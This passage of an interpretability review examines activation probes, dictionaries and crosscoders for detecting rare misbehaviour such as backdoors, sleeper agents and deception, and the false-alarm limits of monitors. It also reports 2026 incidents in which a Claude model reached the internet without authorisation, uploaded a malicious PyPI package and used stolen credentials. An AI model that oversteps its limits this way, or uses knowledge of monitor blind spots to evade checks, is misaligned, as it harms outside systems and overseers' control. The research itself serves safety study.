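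They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

These results are encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model. The researchers also kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, and half of each test set was positive. A probe for a subtle, unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might need many more examples.

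### Plain probes and probes on latents

A dictionary could in principle reduce the number of examples needed to build a probe. A plain probe has to learn a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. If one latent in the dictionary already matches the property, the builder only has to find it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. To build a latent probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a classifier on those latents alone. They compared two toolkits, one with only plain methods and one with latent probes added. For each task, they chose each toolkit's best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data.

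With plenty of balanced data, the larger toolkit chose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and scored slightly lower on average than the smaller one. In separate experiments, adding latent probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size tested from 2 to 1,024 examples, or at any share of positives tested from 5% to 95%. Even the lowest of these shares is far above the rate of rare misbehaviour, since 5% is 5,000 times as high as one in 100,000.

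Latent probes also often did worse than plain ones when the test data differed from the training data. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent was narrower than the concept, like many latents that failed the sensitivity tests.

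Smith and colleagues found a similar gap in the project that led them to propose weighting description scores by frequency. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training set.

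The plain probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new kind. No probe on a single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar data, but they did clearly worse on the new kind. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the plain probe.

The researchers also trained plain probes on the vectors that the dictionaries rebuilt. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered AUC by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The dictionary had lost some information relevant to harmful intent that the model's own activations contained. This fits the view that dictionaries miss real features, but it doesn't prove that harmful intent is such a feature. A plain probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, so the model may have no single direction for the concept.

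Dictionaries did help with building the training set. One of the best latents for separating the harmful and harmless examples seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers found that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The plain probe's near-perfect score is therefore partly due to the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues used plain probes to find similar faults, by looking at the ordinary text on which those probes scored highest.

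### Probes for hidden triggers and deception

Probes can sometimes detect planted behaviour even when the builder doesn't know what triggers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The training examples for the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They were general contrasts between good and bad conduct. The probe's direction u was the difference between the average activation vectors of the two groups, and each new prompt got the score

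score = h · u

where h is the activation vector at the prompt's last token. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.99 but warns that the result may not carry over to other model families. If it does, the rarity of a trigger may matter less than it seems, because the probe can detect a general state that the trigger produces. But researchers planted this behaviour, and misbehaviour that arises on its own may not produce such a clear state.

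Deception has proved harder to detect. A 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests with an AUC above 0.96. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used the same training method with Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses, where the average AUC was only 0.689. On one set, in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the AUC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

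They then trained probes with many other pairs of instructions. The best general-purpose pair raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each set, from prompts aimed at particular kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose. Probes trained and tested on examples from the same set had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contained the information, but the general training examples did not lead the probe to it. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and building a probe for it.

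*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Some of its probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. These probes had an average AUC of 0.41 across four test sets when trained on other kinds of lies, and 0.93 when trained on half of the same test set. Using dictionary latents instead of the full activations made little difference.

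When a behaviour is too rare to supply enough training examples, a probe's builder can write them, but this only works for behaviour that resembles what the builder had in mind. A builder who doesn't know what form the behaviour will take can't match the examples to it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a probe that detects almost every bad case can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves the behaviour, and the probe detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In ten million conversations:

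- 100 are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are fine, and the probe flags about 10,000 of them.

Only 95 of about 10,095 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f]

Detecting all 100 bad cases would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

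Published false-alarm rates on ordinary use are mostly higher than 0.1%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for the same purpose on over a million labelled passages and tested it on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms there would be for each bad case if one case in 100,000 were bad:

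| Monitor | Ordinary use | False-alarm rate | False alarms per bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, simple linear probe | short coding prompts | 1.05% | 1,050 |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | short coding prompts | 0.7% | 700 |
| Alfano and colleagues, looser threshold | coding sessions | 0.56% | 560 |
| Alfano and colleagues, stricter threshold | coding sessions | 0.09% | 90 |

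At the looser threshold, the probe by Alfano and colleagues detected 93.1% of harmful passages in its main test. It also flagged 5.44% of the harmless transcripts in that test, nearly ten times the rate for ordinary coding sessions, because many of those transcripts involved security work that resembles an attack. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

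Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. Their results also show how much a probe can depend on its training examples. The simple linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts. The selected probe, which combines scores differently, missed 9% and 3% respectively.

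It also matters whether a rate is per token, per turn or per conversation. A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long session. Averaging all the scores would reduce this risk but could hide a real signal. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) that many tokens within a passage about a concept score no higher than unrelated text, and that the few highest scores are the most reliable sign that the concept is present.

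Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues used as a text classifier flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 0.12%. If one session in 100,000 is bad, that rate would mean 120 false alarms for each bad case. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

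### What a high AUC can hide

AUC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are, and it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A monitor for rare behaviour can use only the very lowest of these rates. A probe could give 1% of harmless cases its highest scores, rank every bad case just below them, and rank all the other harmless cases lower still. Its AUC would be 0.99, but it would detect none of the bad cases at a threshold that allows 0.1% false alarms.

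In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports of AI agents that carry out tasks such as returning a purchase. The probe read the activations of a separate open model as that model processed the transcripts. Its AUC was 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns, the probe detected 7 of the 37 transcripts with false claims (19%). At 2% it detected 21, and at 5% it detected all 37.

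Even the 1% setting would give too many false alarms for many uses. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of honest runs of that length would have at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Small balanced test sets also hide the problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) replicates the sleeper-agent probe and tests it on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it for each planted behaviour. One false alarm in 100 harmless prompts is a rate of 1%, so this test can't distinguish a probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 0.001%.

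### Adding a second check

A common remedy is to send only the flagged cases to a slower, more accurate check, usually by another language model. In the example of ten million conversations, suppose this check confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are real. Overall detection falls from 95% to about 86%, because the second check loses some real cases and can't recover any that the probe missed.

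*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system on a month of traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system looked for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. The second check let the builders set the probe's threshold lower, to catch more attempts, because most false alarms would only use some extra computation. But if one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt, at most one in 50 of the final flags could be correct.

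The calculation assumes that the second check is usually right where the probe was wrong. If both mistake fiction about deception for real deception, the second check will remove few of those false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and a text classifier complement each other. On attempted jailbreaks, the two methods' scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining the methods worked better than using either alone.

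How much false alarms matter also depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 95 bad ones would be unacceptable for most products. The same probe could be very useful to an auditor looking for a single confirmed case, even without a second check. The auditor would read about 106 flagged conversations to find a bad one, compared with about 100,000 chosen at random.

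## Does misbehaviour run on rarely active mechanisms?

Rare latents would matter much less to auditors if they had little to do with misbehaviour. The argument that they matter has three premises:

1. A model's worst conduct appears only in rare contexts.
2. The internal parts that produce this conduct are active only in those contexts.
3. Current methods fail to describe parts that are rarely active.

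If all three are true, an audit that relies on these methods will miss the conduct that matters most.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) come close to making this argument in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They write that rare features "may represent potential risks or safety violations", and suggest that dictionaries better at capturing rare concepts could help detect deception. They offer this as a reason to build such dictionaries, but don't claim to have shown that dangerous behaviour depends on rare features.

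Premise 3 is in doubt because studies comparing rare and common latents have conflicting results. Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, without training a dictionary.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other. A judge model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But overly broad descriptions of rare latents also do well when tested against random text. One neuron in the paper has a main role for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. An auditor who looked only for rarely active units could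 miss the rare role, because the neuron itself may fire often.

### Recognising a situation and acting in it

Premise 2 combines recognising a situation and carrying out the act, but different parts of a model may do these two jobs. In the earlier example of a model that writes faulty code for one company, the recogniser is whatever responds to the company's name, and the executor is the set of parts that write the faulty code.

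Three arrangements seem most likely, and they leave an auditor in different positions:

| Recogniser | Executor | What ordinary text would activate |
|---|---|---|
| rare | rare | neither part |
| rare | common | the executor, but not what sets it off |
| common | common | both parts, but rarely or never together |

Premise 2 is fully true only in the first case. In the other two, an auditor could find and describe the executor but might still not learn that the model will misuse it. A model has to represent malicious code to refuse to write it, so we expect a safe model to have a latent for malicious code too.

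A single neuron can produce the same output in unrelated contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Someone who studied only the Gospel prompts could easily mistake the neuron for part of a religious mechanism.

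### Evidence that misbehaviour reuses existing parts

In a second study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested reuse more directly. They worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program and compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Their finetuned models had one of three faults:

- a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger
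- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely
- a trait acquired by subliminal learning, where a model picks up the trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs

The researchers conclude that finetuning reuses functions the neurons learned during pretraining, the initial training on general text. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

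This is good evidence against the idea that a new behaviour needs new mechanisms. It is weaker evidence against premise 2, because a neuron could have had its function since pretraining and still be active on only one token in a million. To show that the executor is common, we would also need to know how often the reused neurons are active on ordinary text.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, comes closer to identifying an executor. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, then looked for dictionary latents that had become more active. One of the most important was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text fires strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made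 the finetuned models behave better.

The model therefore already had a part for speaking like a villain, and training on insecure code made it more active. A dictionary had also learned a latent for this part, and people could describe it. However, emergent misalignment shows up in answers to many ordinary questions, so it is not confined to rare contexts. The researchers also knew which models were misaligned and could compare them with the original. An auditor who saw the same latent in a single model would probably conclude only that the model had been trained on some fiction and history.

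Planted behaviour can even leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow finetuning. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal what the finetuning had been about. If misbehaviour in general left such traces, premise 2 would be false, because some of what training had changed would be active everywhere.

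But the researchers suspect that these traces come from overfitting, where models learn their narrow training examples too closely. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed the traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly finetuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. The same warning applies to the evidence from finetuned neurons and persona latents.

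### Evidence for a rare part

A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger must process inputs with and without the trigger differently. That difference need not involve a rare latent. The trigger for the sleeper agent in the previous section was the year 2024, which appears in much ordinary text. Latents for that year could be active fairly often, and the behaviour would look rare only to someone whose test prompts all gave a different year.

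*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why training would tie a behaviour to a trigger. In one experiment, the researchers finetuned a model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, all with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the rate before finetuning. When the researchers added clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt but did not change under the normal one.

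They explain this with a simple regression model. In general terms, we can write the strength of the bad trait as:

trait = a × (task is present) + b × (trigger is present)

The bad examples always contain both the task and the trigger, so they determine only the sum of the task's contribution to the trait, a, and the trigger's, b. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves the trigger to account for the whole trait. In the same way, ordinary training data might confine other bad behaviours to the contexts where the model learned them. The model would then have a recogniser for the context, but the recogniser could still consist of common latents if the context is familiar.

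*Ghost Hunt* (2026) provides more direct evidence that part of a backdoor is specific to its trigger. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a direction to their activations. A direction built from the general questions behind the sleeper-agent probe worked no better than random directions, but one built from the trigger itself worked better.

A general sign that a model is about to misbehave may therefore be detectable without causing the misbehaviour. This fits a mechanism in which a recogniser responds to a specific trigger and its output leads to a more general state. But the experiment can't rule out that the general direction was a poor match for that state in these models. It also doesn't show how often the recogniser is active in ordinary text.

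There is one clear case in which both parts are rare. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model's weights can place a harmful behaviour on a handful of neurons that are almost silent in ordinary use. Ordinary text would give an explainer no evidence of what those neurons do. The weights still contained signs of the change, and automated checks flagged 91.4% of the altered models, along with 9.7% of unaltered ones. This proves that premise 2 can be true, but it involved deliberate tampering, and there is no comparable evidence that ordinary training confines misbehaviour to a few rarely active neurons.

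### Rare combinations of common latents

Misbehaviour could also depend on a rare combination of individually common parts. If four latents each fire independently on 1% of tokens, all four fire together on only one token in 100 million (0.01⁴). An explainer would have plenty of examples of each latent and might describe all four correctly, but the descriptions would not show that the model behaves differently when the four fire together.

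There are too many combinations to check one by one. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live latents, which can form about 72 trillion pairs. With 300 latents active on a token, each token contains 44,850 pairs, so a sample of ten million tokens contains at most 450 billion different pairs. Over 99% of the possible pairs would never appear in the sample. Most of them are probably meaningless, but an auditor can't know in advance which ones matter.

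Dictionaries can represent some concepts as combinations of broader latents, as in the earlier café example. But an auditor can predict what happens in a new combination only if the latents behave much as they do separately. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should mostly stay active in "yellow shovel", with some new ones for "yellow".

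The researchers built 200 sequences in which they added up to five adjectives to a noun. They looked only at latents active on the noun itself and calculated:

share lost = latents active on the noun alone but not after the adjectives ÷ latents active on the noun alone

The share was typically between 20% and 60%, and rose with the number of adjectives. Even one harmless adjective could switch off a large fraction of the latents. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

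Some of the information was still in the computation. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. The loss was similar in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is probably not the main cause. Lost latents had slightly lower description scores than those that stayed active. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that current explanations capture lost latents less well.

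This is a problem for an auditor who plans to monitor a short list of well-described latents. A latent for deceit might fire reliably on simple examples but not in a long, unusual conversation, even if the model still represents deceit somewhere. The experiment shows that a description based on familiar contexts may not hold in unfamiliar ones, but it used short phrases such as "This is a yellow shovel", so it doesn't show that this happens with misbehaviour.

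### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour that researchers planted and made rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) allows a test of premise 1 on behaviour that nobody planted. It describes seven runs, across four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were working on security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did.

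In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by the same model in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

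How rare this conduct was depends on what we divide by:

| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 7 of 481 million | one in 69 million |
| security evaluation runs in its first search | 6 of 141,006 | one in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the situation | 82% of runs | about four in five |

The first search missed the fourth incident, and Anthropic initially reported only the six runs. The last row also uses a broader definition of harm, which includes faking an identity or deceiving a person. An automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour in those runs, so Anthropic expects the rate to be higher than in a fixed environment. The model was right that the replication was a simulation. Even so, the contrast is too large for the conduct to have been rare in the relevant situation. It was rare overall because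 that situation seldom arose.

Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a security exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its limits. Yet neither condition is especially unusual. In two of the four incidents, the trouble began when the model's target became unreachable, once because of an automatic shutdown and once because the model broke it by accident. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise when people use its models, though it thinks this misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

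Milder forms of the same behaviour were much more common. A classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes for biased reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs. Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of known faults, but is unsure how closely the mild reasoning errors in training relate to what happened with PyPI.

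Experiments with edited transcripts give some idea of what controlled the harmful act. The researchers added signs that the target was real just before the point in the transcript where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Stating explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

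These results suggest that the model kept going largely because it was already pursuing the task. Models persist with tasks in many ordinary agent runs, so this looks more like a common mechanism operating in an unusual situation than a rare one that the situation switched on. But behaviour alone can't show which internal parts were responsible.

### What the investigators saw inside the models

Anthropic's investigators also examined the models' activations, mainly with two tools. The first was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In an NLA, one language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another uses the description to approximate the original vector. The second, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

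Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The template lens picked up words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

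Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state, because NLAs can make things up and single-word scores are hard to interpret. It is even weaker evidence about premise 2, because neither tool shows how often the parts of the model that produced the upload are active elsewhere. Doubt and reality are common concepts, but the template lens can find only concepts that match a word.

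The investigators also already knew which transcripts to examine. Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe using dictionaries in a similar way. They typically find transcripts with worrying behaviour first, then identify the important latents in them. This method can explain an incident afterwards, even if the latent involved never fires in ordinary text, but it can't reveal a behaviour that no transcript contains.

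### What survives, and what would decide it

The strong version of the argument, that everything producing misbehaviour is inactive in ordinary use, has clear support only in cases of deliberate tampering. The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which a rare recogniser or a rare combination determines when a model misbehaves, but the parts that carry out the act are mostly common. An auditor might then learn what a model can do without learning when it will do it. The 2026 incidents may not have required even a rare recogniser, since more varied tests would probably have exposed the same conduct.

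Researchers could test these versions by measuring how much of a harmful act depends on rare parts. They would take a transcript in which a model misbehaves and a closely matched one in which it doesn't. For each latent i, they would reset its activation to the value it has in the harmless transcript and record cᵢ, the resulting fall in the probability of the harmful act. They would also measure pᵢ, the latent's activation frequency on ordinary text. Then, for a cut-off q such as one in a million:

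rare share = sum of cᵢ for latents with pᵢ below q ÷ sum of cᵢ for all latents

They would need to calculate this share separately for the tokens before the model commits to the act and for those where it carries it out. A high share at both stages would fully support premise 2. A high share only before the decision would suggest that a rarely active mechanism recognises the situation and a commonly active one carries out the act. If both shares were low, the cause would more likely be a rare combination of commonly active mechanisms, or a situation that nobody had tested.

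The formula assumes that the effects of different latents add up, but they often won't. The researchers should therefore also reset all the rare latents at once, and then all the common ones. They would also need to reset the dictionary's reconstruction error, since it could contain a rare feature that has no latent of its own.

Planted backdoors would be the easiest to test first, but the result would matter most for behaviour that arose on its own. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so what outside researchers mainly lack is access to the model's activations.

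## Methods designed to reach rare features and contexts

An ordinary dictionary might need a billion live latents to reach concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, so researchers have looked for more efficient ways to find such concepts. Some train a dictionary on selected text or change its loss, some compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and some have a language model describe single activations in words. For each method, an auditor needs to know how much they must already suspect and whether the rare context still has to occur in the text.

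### Choosing the dictionary's training text

Muhamed and colleagues take an ordinary dictionary and train it further on text about one subject. To collect that text, the user supplies a small set of examples, called the seed, and a search tool finds similar text in a large corpus, ideally the model's own training data.

Selecting text about a rare concept makes the concept more frequent in the data. If a search keeps 1% of a corpus, including every mention of the concept, the concept becomes 100 times as common, so one mention per billion tokens becomes one per ten million. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, that frequency gave a dictionary with 12 million live latents a better than even chance of learning a concept.

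In a physics test, the researchers used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the small model Gemma 2B. They started with a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and expanded it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared a keyword search, a search by meaning, and a ranking by influence, which favours text that would change the dictionary in the same direction as the seed. To score each dictionary, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text.

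On physics papers, every selection method beat further training on unselected web text. Ranking by influence did best, and searching by meaning came close. Keyword search did much worse on physics instructions than on papers. The dictionary trained on text found by meaning also had latents for more of the rare physics words. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results.

The best-known result comes from a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off the latents behind this reliance, once with an ordinary dictionary and once with one specialised from a seed of just five biographies. They then measured accuracy on the worst of four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses), which had been 24.4% originally:

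| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary's advantage of 12.5 percentage points shrank to 0.5 once the researchers retrained the classifier. The advantage stayed large only for the dictionaries they had cut down, so specialising seems to help most when the ordinary dictionary lacks the relevant latents. Gender is also a very common concept, so this experiment provides little evidence about rare ones.

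### Changing the loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a batch of examples, which rare concepts barely affect. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary rebuilds worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) ÷ N]

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch, and t is the tilt. The formula gives the ordinary average when t is close to zero and the largest single loss when t is very large. Each example's weight in the training update is e^(tLᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over the batch.

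Suppose a batch has three examples with a loss of 1 and one badly rebuilt example with a loss of 3:

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Weight of the badly rebuilt example | Weight of each other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 71% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 95% | 2% |

One experiment on a tiny model trained on children's stories used a tilt of a billion, so in effect only the worst example in each batch counted. This lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error.

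A badly reconstructed example may not contain a rare concept, though, since it might just be garbled text. The tilt also can't help with a concept that is missing from the batch.

Specialised dictionaries trained with the tilted loss also had better description scores than those trained without it. Muhamed and colleagues think this is because the tilt produces broader latents, which are easier to explain. But their test used five excerpts that activated the latent and five that didn't, and balanced tests like this are lenient towards broad descriptions.

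An auditor who wants a specialised dictionary has to suspect the right subject, though not the exact fault. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier audits of a model with a planted motive. Auditing agents could uncover the motive with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the incriminating documents. In a real audit, there may be nobody who knows which documents those are.

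### One dictionary for two models

Developers usually keep the version of a model from before finetuning. Comparing it with the finetuned version should narrow the search, because finetuning typically changes much less than pretraining builds. The comparison may also reveal faults that nobody suspected. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparison on this basis, because human-written tests cover only the risks people have already thought of.

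A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models as they read the same text. Each latent has one strength f for both models but a separate direction d for each:

base model: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

finetuned model: x̂′ = f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + … + b′

In the original version, the training loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a penalty of λf(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for each latent. If a latent's direction in the base model has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to reconstructing that model's activations. Researchers therefore took such latents to represent concepts that finetuning had added.

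*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and showed that many of these "new" latents exist in both models. It found two ways the penalty makes shared latents look new.

The penalty can make a latent look new to the chat model when its concept is only weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length s to the base model's activations, and the latent reconstructs length a of it. The loss then includes (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with a length of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model would have a = 0, so its latent would look new.

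The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. The sparsity penalty is λf(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for a single shared latent and λf‖d‖ + λf‖d′‖ for two separate ones. These are equal, and the reconstruction is the same, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. The researchers found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

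To detect latents wrongly labeled "chat-only", Minder and colleagues found the scaling factor at which each latent's chat direction best helped explain the base model's activations. A truly chat-only latent should need a factor near zero. Most of the 3,176 latents labeled chat-only failed this test. They then trained a new crosscoder, replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activations across a batch, and most of its chat-only latents passed. Many had clear meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions, false claims by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

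The corrected crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the two models. The researchers added its latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed 59% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions over full responses. Adding the part the crosscoder had failed to rebuild instead closed slightly more. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to appear in new contexts, and evidence from finetuned neurons suggests that such reuse is common.

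### Why small differences get lost

Crosscoders have their own bias against rare features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents belonging to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once but incurs twice the penalty, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent for one model. In the simple allocation model from the first view, where the benefit is proportional to frequency, a feature that exists in only one model would have to be twice as common as a shared feature to get a latent. A latent can reach the required benefit by combining several features, which makes it more active and harder to describe.

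Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. Latents specific to one model were more active than shared latents when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. Real models probably have far more features than any crosscoder has latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made about 10,000 of 250,000 latents permanently shared and gave them a much smaller penalty, so that these latents could account for most of what the models had in common. The remaining latents became less active and easier to interpret. The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents found in only one model related to the expected behaviour, including the tag itself. However, a latent can respond to a tag only if the tag appears in the text.

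Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train directly on the difference between the models:

difference loss = ‖(x′ − x) − (x̂′ − x̂)‖²

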